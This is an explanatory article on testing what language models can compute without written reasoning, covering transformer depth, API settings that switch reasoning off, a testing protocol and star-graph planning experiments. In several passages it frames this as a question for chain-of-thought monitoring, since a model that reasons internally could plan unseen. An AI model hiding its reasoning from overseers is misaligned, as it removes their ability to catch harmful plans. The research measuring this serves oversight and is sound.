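# Testing what language models can work out without written reasoning: planning depth, few-shot prompting and comparisons with reasoning mode off

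## What a model can compute before it writes anything

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. When asked a question, it can write out intermediate steps before answering or answer straight away. Models do much better on hard problems when they write the steps. Researchers still study direct answers because a correct one has to come either from memory or from computation inside the model. If a problem is new and needs a known number of steps, a correct direct answer shows that the model can do that many steps internally. The tests range from finding a route through a small graph to chaining facts and solving competition mathematics problems without written steps, but the reasoning behind all of them depends on how these models process text.

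### From a question to the first answer token

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, calls each layer a "block" and lists its parts as attention, a feedforward module, normalisation and shortcut connections.

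Attention and the feedforward module perform most of the model's computation. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much to draw from that token and each earlier one, then mixes information from their vectors into the token's own vector. The feedforward module transforms the vector at each position separately. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern both modules, and they stay fixed while the model answers.

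Raschka asks which two numbers have a sum of 10 and a product of 21. Suppose a model with 40 layers is given this question. The question becomes about fifteen tokens, and their vectors enter layer 1 together. In the early layers, attention might link "10" to "sum" and "21" to "product". In the middle layers, the vector at the final position might encode the factor pairs of 21, and some layers later the one pair that adds up to 10. (These steps are schematic. What a given layer does on such a question depends on the weights, and researchers have to find it out by experiment.) After layer 40, an output layer turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one, ideally "3".

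A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in a prediction for the next token. To get the rest of the answer, the software appends "3" to the text and runs another forward pass, which yields "and", and then another, which yields "7". Predicting "7" is easier than predicting "3" because the model only has to subtract the 3 already in the text from 10.

### Why the number of steps is fixed

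Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l. Each layer computes

h(i, l) = F_l( h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(i, l−1) )

where F_l stands for everything layer l does. A vector depends only on vectors from one layer down, at the same position or earlier ones. Between the embeddings and the output of a model with L layers there are therefore L such steps in sequence, whether the question is trivial or very hard.

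A longer prompt barely increases the depth of the computation a model can do before it writes anything. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that more input makes the computation wider but never deeper, and that depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. This is slightly too strong if depth is counted in elementary operations, because attention adds up contributions from every position, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a model with vectors of 4,000 numbers, going from a context of one token to a context of a billion less than doubles the depth.

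The formula also shows which way information can travel. Suppose layer 30 computes that 3 and 7 are the factors to try. Layers 31 to 40 can use that result at the same position and at later ones, but layer 5 cannot use it at any position, because its input comes from layer 4. If the next step of the problem needs a computation that only layer 5's weights can do, the model cannot take that step until the forward pass ends, the software picks a token, and the token's embedding enters layer 1 of the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) centres on the argument that written tokens are the only route by which a result from a late layer can get back to an early one.

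A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits back into the model, while each of the model's internal vectors contains thousands of numbers. But the model can use every token it writes in later computation. After writing T tokens, a model with L layers can have carried out roughly T × L layer-steps in sequence, compared with L for a direct answer.

None of this limits how much a model computes side by side. Every layer processes all positions at once, so while the final position is passing through layer 10, each earlier position is passing through layer 10 too, and may be working out something useful. In the example, the position of "21" can already be assembling factor pairs for the final position to pick up through attention. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the transformer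 in just these terms, as capable of vast parallel computation and only limited serial computation. (The "opaque serial depth" of their title is the longest chain of computation a system can run without passing through something humans can read.)

The earlier positions, however, have no access to what comes after them. If a prompt gives a table first and the question last, the model processes the table without access to the question. Positions after the question can draw on both, which may be why filler tokens (tokens without relevant content placed before the answer) improve direct answers on some tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found this improvement for competition mathematics.

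### What the theorems settle

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a network of simple logic gates can solve when its depth stays constant as the input grows. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a network of T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but gives the model substantially more power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input.

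These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they say very little about where a particular model will fail. A theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu from 2024, which *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) takes as its starting point, makes the gap vivid. It guarantees that a transformer with L layers fails at applying L functions one after another whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

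with H attention heads per layer, d the dimension of each head, p the bits of precision and n the input size. Put in 32 heads, dimension 128 and 16 bits, and the left side is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. Even for a model with a single layer, the guarantee then begins only at n = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits, and each further layer pushes it out enormously. So there is a ceiling, and for any real model someone has to go and measure where it lies.

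### Designs that add depth

Some newer models, called looped transformers, get more sequential steps out of the same weights by sending their vectors through the same layers more than once before predicting a token. Raschka's main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, which runs its 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. The number of steps per token is still fixed in that model. But in a research model from 2025, the person running it chooses the number of loops, such as 8, 32 or 64.

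A more radical change is to feed the final vector directly back to the first layer, with no token in between. Meta's COCONUT works this way, so the rule that only written tokens lead back to layer 1 doesn't apply to it. Sheffield and colleagues count its depth as the depth of one forward pass multiplied by the number of such steps. Researchers use the term latent reasoning for any multi-step computation that a model does in its activations without writing it out. An ordinary transformer does some latent reasoning in every forward pass, but COCONUT can do much more.

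Whether a leading commercial model has made such a change is partly guesswork. Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops part of its network, and wrote that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. Raschka considers the looping likely but unconfirmed, and argues that a looped model can still write out its reasoning, because looping only adds computation before each token. Raschka is right about the written reasoning, and Astra does write reasoning tokens, as its predecessors did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would fit either a modest amount of looping or more layers.

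### Chain of thought and reasoning mode

A chain of thought (CoT) is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer. For the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, Raschka gives a chain that starts with 5 and 5, notes that the sum is right but the product is 25, goes back, and arrives at 3 and 7. The model writes each attempt as text, so the attempt enters the next forward pass at layer 1. Early versions of the technique relied on prompting. Nye and colleagues (2021), who called it a scratchpad, and Wei and colleagues (2022) showed that models solve more multi-step problems when they write out the steps.

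Developers later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the chain takes whatever form helps the model reach it. Users often cannot see the chain. OpenAI, for example, does not return the text of its models' reasoning tokens. A single problem can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens.

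Many of these models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. With it on, the model writes a separate chain of thought before its reply. With it off, it begins the reply at once, though nothing in the switch itself stops it from working through the problem in the visible text. A no-CoT answer is stricter: the model gives the answer immediately and writes no intermediate steps anywhere in the output. (The vocabulary differs between companies. OpenAI's control for this is "reasoning effort", with "none" as its lowest value, and its documentation uses "reasoning mode" for a choice between standard and more expensive processing. Anthropic's word is "thinking".)

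The option to turn reasoning off is less common than it was, at least among top-end models. Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type* says OpenAI's models first accepted a reasoning effort of "none" with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists three models in the GPT-6 family that still accept it, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reject it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says thinking is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8, on by default but possible to disable in Claude Sonnet 5, and always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

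### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

How well a model does without written steps also depends on how the tester presents the task. A zero-shot prompt contains the instructions and the problem but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples before the problem. In a no-CoT test, these would be questions followed directly by their answers. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them through further training, usually on many examples of the task.

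None of the three changes the number of layers. Solved examples add width by making the prompt longer, and fine-tuning changes what the layers compute. If a model does better with examples than without, it is making better use of depth it already had. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for prompting or training that brings out an ability a model may already have.

Testers cannot always choose among these methods. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to find routes through graphs in a single forward pass. They had to test the newer GPT-5.4 with few-shot prompts because OpenAI does not offer public fine-tuning for it.

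### Two reasons for measuring direct answers

One reason to test what a model can compute before it writes anything is that developers and outside evaluators read chains of thought to catch models planning something they should not. How far they can rely on this depends partly on how much a model can do without writing. Korbak and colleagues called in 2025 for tests of what models can reason through in a single forward pass. Astra's release made the question more pressing. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the model seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

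The other reason is that hidden reasoning adds expense and delay. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and the user waits while the model writes them. For models that allow it, OpenAI suggests turning reasoning off when speed is critical and the task doesn't benefit from written steps, as in voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification.

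## Switching reasoning off and checking that it is off

A model with its reasoning mode off can still reason in its visible reply. A score "without reasoning" can therefore come from any of three conditions, which place very different demands on the model.

### One question under three conditions

Suppose the question is 17 × 23 + 48. The product is 391, so the answer is 439.

| Condition | What the model might write | What it must work out before writing |
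|---|---|---|
| Free reply, reasoning mode off | "17 × 23 is 391, and adding 48 gives 439." | Only how to begin |
| Answer-only reply | "439" | At least the start of the answer |
| First-token answer, with options A 429, B 439, C 449, D 459 | "B" | The whole answer |

The free reply contains a chain of thought even though reasoning mode is off. The model writes 391 before it adds 48, so no forward pass has to do more than one easy step.

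A reply that contains only the answer is a no-CoT answer, but it can still take several forward passes. Some tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) keep numbers of up to three digits whole. Others, including those of Alibaba's Qwen models, split every number into single digits, so a model that uses one takes three passes to write 439, the answer to 17 × 23 + 48. It can get the 4 from a rough estimate, 20 × 20 plus about 50, and leave the 3 until it has written the 4. The last digit needs only 7 × 3 + 8. The middle digit still takes some work because it depends on the carries, but the model can start writing before it has the whole number.

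A first-token answer removes this head start. All four options in the table begin with 4 and end in 9, so neither a rough estimate nor a check of the last digit identifies the right one. But random guessing now scores 1/4, so the tester needs more questions to show that a model does better.

In both no-CoT conditions, anything the model writes after its answer is harmless, because later tokens cannot change earlier ones. If a model writes "441", explains its answer and then corrects it to "439", only the first number counts.

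### Settings that turn reasoning off

The most direct way to switch reasoning off is a setting in the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a company's model. Xu and colleagues set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" for their star-graph test, in which the model must name the first step of a route. In preliminary runs, they tried the prompt they used for fine-tuned models, which ended by asking for only an integer. Models without that fine-tuning often added explanations or reasoning steps, so Xu and colleagues also had to make the prompt stricter.

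Some settings that seem to switch reasoning off may still allow some of it. The lowest thinking level on some of Google's Gemini 3 models, "minimal", "does not guarantee that thinking is off", according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*. The "between_tools" setting on Claude Sonnet 5.5 stops the model from thinking before it replies but lets it write short progress updates between tool calls. If the tester gives it no tools, the response contains only text, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*.

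Switching thinking off can also make some of it appear in the visible reply. With thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes the internal tags that mark its thinking into its visible text, mostly in work that uses many tools. Anthropic adds that instructions not to think or reason make this worse. This complicates testing, because Xu and colleagues needed both the off setting and a strict instruction for GPT-5.4.

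A tester can also miss reasoning that did take place. On Claude 5 and later models, the API by default returns thinking as a block with an empty text field, so code that searches for reasoning text may wrongly record the answer as direct. The presence of the block shows that the model reasoned. The output token count does too, because Anthropic bills for the full thinking whether or not it returns the text. For example, a reply of "439" billed as 250 output tokens must have included reasoning.

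A setting can also get lost when a model is accessed through a reseller. APIYI, a reseller, tested GPT-6 Astra over three routes. OpenAI's own API and Microsoft's Azure both returned an error when a request set a parameter that the model does not support, while the third route accepted the parameter and ignored it. When requests asked for the highest reasoning effort, "max", all three routes labelled the responses "xhigh". On OpenAI's API the model used 278 to 379 reasoning tokens at "max" against 246 at "xhigh", so the higher level may well have taken effect, but on the third route there was no difference. These are a vendor's own small tests and I would not rely on the exact figures, but they show why a tester should trust token counts over the label on a response.

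### Prefills, instructions and solved examples

Prefilling means writing the opening words of the model's reply for it. Claude then continues from where that text ends, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. In his tests of mathematics without written steps, Greenblatt started each Claude reply with "Answer:". For models that do not allow prefilling, he put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead. This gives less control because the model still generates the start of its reply. Even a prefill does not guarantee an immediate answer, because it makes a number the likely next token but the model can still write "Let's see" after "Answer:".

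Some of the strongest models also no longer accept prefills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models return an error if a request contains a prefill, as their 5.1 predecessors did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still prefill any text.

Format instructions work on any model that follows them. Xu and colleagues settled on a stricter prompt that banned explanations and intermediate reasoning in both the system prompt and the question, and asked for the answer between a pair of tags. Qwen 2.5-7B still wrote out its reasoning, both with and without solved examples, so they dropped it from the prompted test. This may be partly because they used the base version, which had no dedicated training to follow instructions, though the larger Qwen 2.5-32B was also a base version and stayed in the test.

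Xu and colleagues had good reason to exclude Qwen 2.5-7B from the prompted experiments. Scoring its replies as they stood would have measured its performance with written reasoning, while marking all replies with such reasoning wrong would have measured whether it followed instructions. However, the prompted results therefore cannot show what the model could do without writing out its reasoning. It stayed in the fine-tuning experiments, where training on answers alone taught it the format along with the task.

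If a model's thinking is always on, instructions may not affect its hidden reasoning. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A tight limit on output length does not force a direct answer either, because thinking tokens count towards the limit and the reply can end before the model has written any visible text.

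Solved examples often work better than instructions because they show the model the format to copy. Xu and colleagues gave three, each a graph followed by a bare answer in tags, and Greenblatt gave ten in his mathematics tests. But a higher score with examples may reflect better use of the model's layers or just fewer replies in the wrong format. Testers can separate the two only by recording how many replies were in the wrong format with and without examples.

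### Gemini 3 Pro, and what to do with rejected replies

Gemini 3 Pro is harder to test without reasoning because users cannot disable its thinking, as Google's Japanese documentation page *Gemini が考えています* confirms. To test the model on questions that chain several facts, Greenblatt accessed it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and prefilled its replies. Every prompt contained twenty solved examples, which greatly reduced how often Gemini reasoned. He also capped the output at 20 tokens and counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong.

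Gemini might sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance that something like this had greatly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10%. There is some evidence against it. Gemini scored at or near chance on questions that chain four facts, as expected of a model that answers immediately. The scores also barely changed when he raised the cap far above 20 tokens, which gave any hidden reasoning much more room. The workaround could also have lowered the scores, since a prefilled reply is an unusual input for Gemini.

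Greenblatt also varied how many times the prompt repeated the question and how many filler tokens followed it. Gemini returned reasoning much more often under some of these settings, so he left Gemini out of that comparison. When replies containing reasoning are rejected and counted as wrong, a prompt that only increases how often the model reasons appears to make it less able.

The rule for scoring rejected replies can change a result considerably. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions directly, gets 48 of them right, and writes out reasoning on the other 20. Counting those 20 as wrong gives a score of 48%. Leaving them out gives 60%, which is probably too high if the model tends to reason on hard questions, because this removes hard questions from the test. If the model could have answered all 20 correctly without written reasoning, the true score would be 68%. Readers can work out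 this range only if they know the rejection rate as well as the headline score.

Testers can at least keep hard questions in the test by repeating them until the model answers directly. Greenblatt did this for one question on which Gemini always reasoned at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token. He raised the temperature to 0.3 and resampled until the reply contained no reasoning. Gemini was right all eight times.

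### How close this comes to a single forward pass

With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-5.4 writes an opening answer tag before the number. The tag takes several tokens and therefore several forward passes, so Xu and colleagues' description of the model as solving each graph in a single pass is only nearly right. Because the tag is the same in every reply, its tokens carry no result back to the first layer. They add positions to compute in, much as filler tokens do, without adding depth.

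The digits of an answer are different, because the model chooses them. A star graph with ten branches of three nodes has 31 nodes including the centre, so many of its labels need two digits. A Qwen model writes a two-digit label in two passes, and the second pass can use the digit from the first. The advantage is small, since the first digit must already be right, but a strict count of layers should allow for it.

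A tester using a closed API sees only the reply, the token counts and the bill. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect how many layers GPT-5.4 has, whether it runs any of them twice, or what text the server adds to a request. The evidence that GPT-5.4 did no hidden reasoning is therefore indirect. Its accuracy fell to chance on the deepest graphs, whereas even Qwen 2.5-7B solved graphs of depth 20 once Xu and colleagues had trained it to write out the route. With a hidden chain of thought, GPT-5.4 would probably have solved much deeper graphs than it did.

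OpenAI tells developers using the GPT-6 models to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". With reasoning off, a tester should therefore be able to see how much probability the model gave to the answers A, B, C and D at the first token, which is more informative than seeing only the letter it picked.

### Which current models allow it

The table is current as of early December 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Google rows cover Gemini 3, the generation before Gemini 4.

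| Model | Can a user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with effort "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes for thinking before the reply, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
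| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Nearly, with "minimal", but without a guarantee |

Clean no-CoT results therefore come mostly from smaller or older models, and results for the top models depend on workarounds like Greenblatt's.

As a workaround, a tester could send Fable 5.2 a large set of questions and keep only the replies that have no thinking block. This would bias the test toward questions that are easy for the model, because Claude decides whether each request needs thinking and may skip it on simple ones.

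### A protocol for a no-CoT test

1. State which condition the test uses: an answer-only reply or a first-token answer. For a first-token answer, run the options through the model's own tokeniser and check that each begins with a different token.
2. Use a model with a documented off setting if one will do. Record the exact version (Xu and colleagues list theirs as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05), the date, the setting and the company that served the requests. Call the developer's own API where possible.
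3. Give the model no tools, because it can move its reasoning into tool calls.
4. Ask for the answer alone in a fixed format, and add a prefill if the model accepts one. If the prompt includes solved examples, show bare answers and take the examples from outside the test set.
5. Cap the output slightly above the length of the longest valid answer. Then rerun a sample with a much higher cap. If accuracy jumps, the model was probably using the extra room to reason.
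6. Log the full reply, any reasoning blocks, the number of reasoning tokens and the total number of output tokens for every request. Flag each reply that cost more tokens than its visible text can explain.
7. Decide before the run how to treat replies that contain reasoning. Counting them as wrong is the cautious choice for a headline score. Score only the first answer in each reply.
8. Report the rate of rejected replies separately for each model, prompt and level of difficulty, along with the accuracy on the replies that remain.
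9. Run two controls. With reasoning on, the model should get nearly all the questions right, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on Greenblatt's chained facts with 96.8%. With reasoning off, it should fall to chance on versions of the task that are far too long to do without writing. If it doesn't, look for hidden reasoning or a shortcut in the questions.

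## Measuring planning depth with star graphs

To measure how many steps a model can take without writing them down, a tester needs a problem of adjustable length, with wording that does not give away the answer. Xu and colleagues used route-finding in star graphs, a task from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A star graph has a central node from which several branches of equal length run outward. The number of branches is the branch factor, k, and the number of edges in each branch is the planning depth, m. The graph therefore has k × m edges and k × m + 1 nodes.

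The prompt lists the graph's edges, then names the source (the centre) and the target (the end of one branch). The model must name the first node after the source on the path to the target. Xu and colleagues ask only for this node because there is only one way onward from it.

### A worked example

For each question, a program builds the graph, numbers the nodes at random, shuffles the edges and picks one branch at random to hold the target. With three branches of depth 3, the result might look like this:

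Edges: 1-8, 7-3, 9-4, 5-1, 2-9, 6-0, 7-5, 3-6, 7-2. Source: 7. Target: 8.

Only one edge contains 8, and it leads to 1. The other edge at 1 leads to 5, which is next to the source, so the answer is 5. The other two branches are 7, 3, 6, 0 and 7, 2, 9, 4.

If the branches through 3 and 2 stopped after one node, the labels 3 and 2 would each occur once in the list, while 5 would still occur twice. A model could then pick out 5 by counting, without following any edges. With equal branches, 3, 5 and 2 all occur twice, so nothing close to the source distinguishes one of its neighbours from the others.

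Partial work doesn't help either. The innermost and outermost edges show that 7 is connected to 3, 5 and 2, and that 8 is connected to 1, but they give no basis for choosing 5 over 3 or 2. To beat random guessing, a model has to connect the end of at least one branch back to a neighbour of the source.

Shuffling the edges matters as much as making the branches equal in length. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained small models on lists that shuffled the branches but kept each branch's edges together and in order. With the source and target at the start of the prompt, the models learned the task in all 11 training runs at every branch factor from 2 to 5. When Frydenlund shuffled the individual edges, they never learned it. In an ordered list, the answer is always the same number of positions before the target, so a model can find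 it without following the branch. Numbering the nodes at random prevents a similar shortcut, in which a model exploits labels that run in sequence along a branch.

### Ways of finding the answer

Backtracking, the method used above, starts at the target and moves towards the source one edge at a time. It involves no choices, because each node on a branch has only one neighbour nearer the centre.

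A forward search starts at the source and follows all the branches in parallel. In the example, it goes from 7 to 3, 5 and 2, then to 6, 1 and 9, then to 0, 8 and 4. When the search reaches 8, the model must still have a record that this branch began at 5. The search takes about as many rounds as backtracking but has to keep track of k branches, each with its starting node. Following the branches one after another would mean keeping track of less at once but could take up to about k × m steps.

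With two branches, that last method requires the model to trace only one. If that branch does not end at the target, the answer must be the other branch. Elimination saves no depth, since the model still has to trace a full branch, but it can trace either one.

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of these methods in a small transformer, with 8 layers and 1.6 million weights, that they trained from scratch on the task. They measured how much of the final position's attention to the edges fell on the target's own branch. Evenly spread attention would give a share of 1/k. The share was well above that on graphs with three or more branches that the model had learned to solve. In the attention maps for four and five branches, earlier layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes closer to the source, as backtracking would predict. With two branches, the share stayed near one half whether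 or not the model solved the graph, which Xu and colleagues attributed to elimination.

This is suggestive, but it covers only graphs of depth 3. It also tracks attention only from the final position, so any edges the model linked at earlier positions would not show up. There is no such evidence for GPT-5.4, which is a closed model.

### Why depth 2 does not count

In a graph of depth 2, the answer is the only node joined to the target. If the edges included 7-5 and 5-8 and the target were 8, a model could find the 8 in the list and return the 5 beside it. Transformers do this easily with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token next to it. Xu and colleagues therefore start at depth 3, the shortest depth at which one lookup must use the result of another. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already acknowledged that graphs this short are easy to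 learn.

### Skill and the depth ceiling

A model that picks one of the source's neighbours at random is right 1/k of the time, so raw accuracy means different things at different branch factors. Xu and colleagues rescale it:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Random guessing gives a skill of 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

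A model could get an intermediate value by, for example, solving some graphs and guessing on the rest. Or it might trace one branch of each graph, answer correctly if that branch is the right one, and otherwise guess among the others. This second strategy gives an accuracy of 2/k, which with three branches is 67%, or a skill of 0.5.

Skill can also be negative, because "random guessing" here assumes that the model can recognise the source's neighbours. In the worked example, a model that backtracks along the right branch but stops one lookup early would answer 1 and score worse than a model that picks at random from 3, 5 and 2. Fine-tuned models often made such errors when Xu and colleagues tested them on graphs deeper than those they had trained on.

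To decide whether a model can plan at a given depth, Xu and colleagues test it with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. The depth counts if the model beats guessing at any one of these branch factors in a one-sided binomial test. For n correct answers out of N, the test requires

Σ (from i = n to N) C(N, i) × (1/k)^i × (1 − 1/k)^(N−i) ≤ 0.00001

The left side is the probability that a guesser would get n or more right. The greatest depth that passes is the model's depth ceiling.

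With five branch factors, a model that guesses at random would pass at a given depth at most about five times in 100,000, so false positives are not a concern. But with ten branches and 100 test graphs, a model needs only 26 correct answers to pass, so a model with a ceiling of 6, for example, can still get most graphs of depth 6 wrong.

The bar also moves with the size of the test. Xu and colleagues gave the GPT models 100 graphs per setting, to save money, and the Qwen models 2,048. The formula gives these minimum scores:

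| Branches | Random guessing | Needed on 100 graphs | Needed on 2,048 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 72% (skill 0.44) | about 55% (skill just under 0.1) |
| 10 | 10% | 26% (skill 0.18) | about 13% (skill about 0.03) |

A model with a true skill of 0.1 at every branch factor would almost always fail the test with 100 graphs and pass it with 2,048. The test therefore probably understates the GPT models' ceilings relative to those of the Qwen models, and average skill is a fairer way to compare the two families.

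### Does depth m take m steps?

Backtracking needs m − 1 sequential lookups, although Xu and colleagues state that it needs exactly m steps. In the worked example, m is 3 and the two lookups go from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5. Another step would confirm that 5 is next to the source, but a model can skip it if it knows when to stop, as it might after training at a single depth or seeing solved examples of the same depth. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, notes that small models trained on graphs of one size don't learn this check. Counting m − 1 lookups also fits better with leaving out depth 2, which would then need one lookup rather than two.

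The larger problem with the claim is that the lookups need not happen one after another. Take a branch of depth 5 that runs from the source S through A, B, C and D to the target T. Backtracking from T to D, C, B and A takes four lookups in sequence. But a transformer processes all positions at once. In one round it can join A-B and B-C into a segment from A to C, and C-D and D-T into a segment from C to T. A second round joins the two segments, which links T directly to A.

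Each round of merging can double the length of the segments, so r rounds can link up to 2^r edges:

| Planning depth | Lookups when backtracking | Rounds of merging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 17 | 16 | 4 |

A real model would also need a layer or so to pair up the two ends of each edge and another to read off the answer, but the number of layers would still grow with the logarithm of m rather than with m.

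There is good evidence that transformers can learn to do this. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a 6-layer transformer on graphs that required it to look up to 20 steps ahead, and it solved them almost perfectly. If it had followed one edge per layer, it could have looked only about six steps ahead. To see how it solved the graphs, they altered its attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. On almost all the graphs they analysed, they could trace a chain of merges leading to the output. They found no such chain when they ran the same analysis on an untrained model. Many of the merges did not join the longest segments available, probably because the model needed fewer than six layers.

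Theoretical work supports this. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which each lookup depends on the one before. They proved that an efficient transformer needs a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of lookups, and that this many is enough. Models they trained on the task followed the same threshold. They also showed that a transformer can find which nodes of a graph are connected using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's diameter. Their proof that a much shallower transformer of limited width cannot do this assumes a well-known conjecture about parallel computing.

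Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer that writes out its search, with computer-checked proofs. With L layers, for L of 3 or more, it can look 1 + 2^(L−3) steps ahead before each move, so six layers give 9 steps and ten give 129. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and the model's vectors have to grow with the number of nodes.

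Linking edges is harder for a language model than for Saparov and colleagues' transformer, because each position in a language model can draw only on earlier ones, while their transformer let every position attend to every other. In the worked example, the edge 5-1 comes after 1-8, so the model can record at the position of 5-1 that 5 leads to 8. If the order were reversed, it would have to make the same link at the position of 1-8, so it needs separate rules for the two orders. It also has to link edges on every branch, because the target comes after the edges in Xu and colleagues' prompts.

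Frydenlund (2024) proved that a transformer with this restriction can still solve the task, though the solution is complicated. But the restriction makes the task harder to learn. In experiments published the following year, Frydenlund listed each branch's edges in order but mixed them with edges from other branches. Small models could learn the task this way, but failed when the order was fully random.

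Planning depth therefore measures the problem, not the number of steps a model took to solve it. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 beat guessing at depth 7 but not at depth 8. Both depths need three rounds of merging, so a shortage of layers could not explain the difference if the model merged segments as efficiently as possible. The model may instead follow one edge at a time, merge shorter segments than it could, or make errors that add up as the branches get longer. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of layers directly in the small transformer. It could not learn depth 4 with 8 layers, and increasing the number to 16 or 32 did not help. At least in that model, the limit came from what the layers had learned to do in training.

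### How the task began, and what later work revised

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task to show a weakness in the standard way of training language models, and they asked for the whole route, which is 7, 5, 1, 8 in the worked example. During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, a method called teacher forcing. To predict 1, it already has the 5 and needs only the edge 5-1. The model can learn to predict every node after the first this way, one edge at a time, without using the target.

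They called this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn the real task only from predicting the first node, and partial progress doesn't reduce the loss on that token. If a model has to combine l operations and could choose each from C candidates, there are C^l combinations (10,000 for four operations with ten candidates each), and nearly all the wrong ones score equally badly.

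The results fitted this account. After training, GPT-2 Large found the route on 48.9% of graphs with two branches, 19.4% with five and 10.3% with ten, about what guessing would give. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the source as the first node, the model almost always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. Training the model on the route in reverse, from target to source, raised its accuracy above 99%, because each step then takes a single lookup.

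But the shortcut cannot fully explain the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to give only the first node, which leaves no later tokens where the shortcut could apply, and it still did no better than guessing. They took this as support for their view that the first node is hard to learn by itself, and that the shortcut does harm by removing the training signal that the other nodes would have provided. Xu and colleagues adopted this first-node version of the task.

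Xu and colleagues' small transformer succeeded at depth 3 but failed at depth 4. This is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present their success at depth 3 as contrary to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the source as part of a branch, so their shortest graphs, of length 5, have a planning depth of 4.

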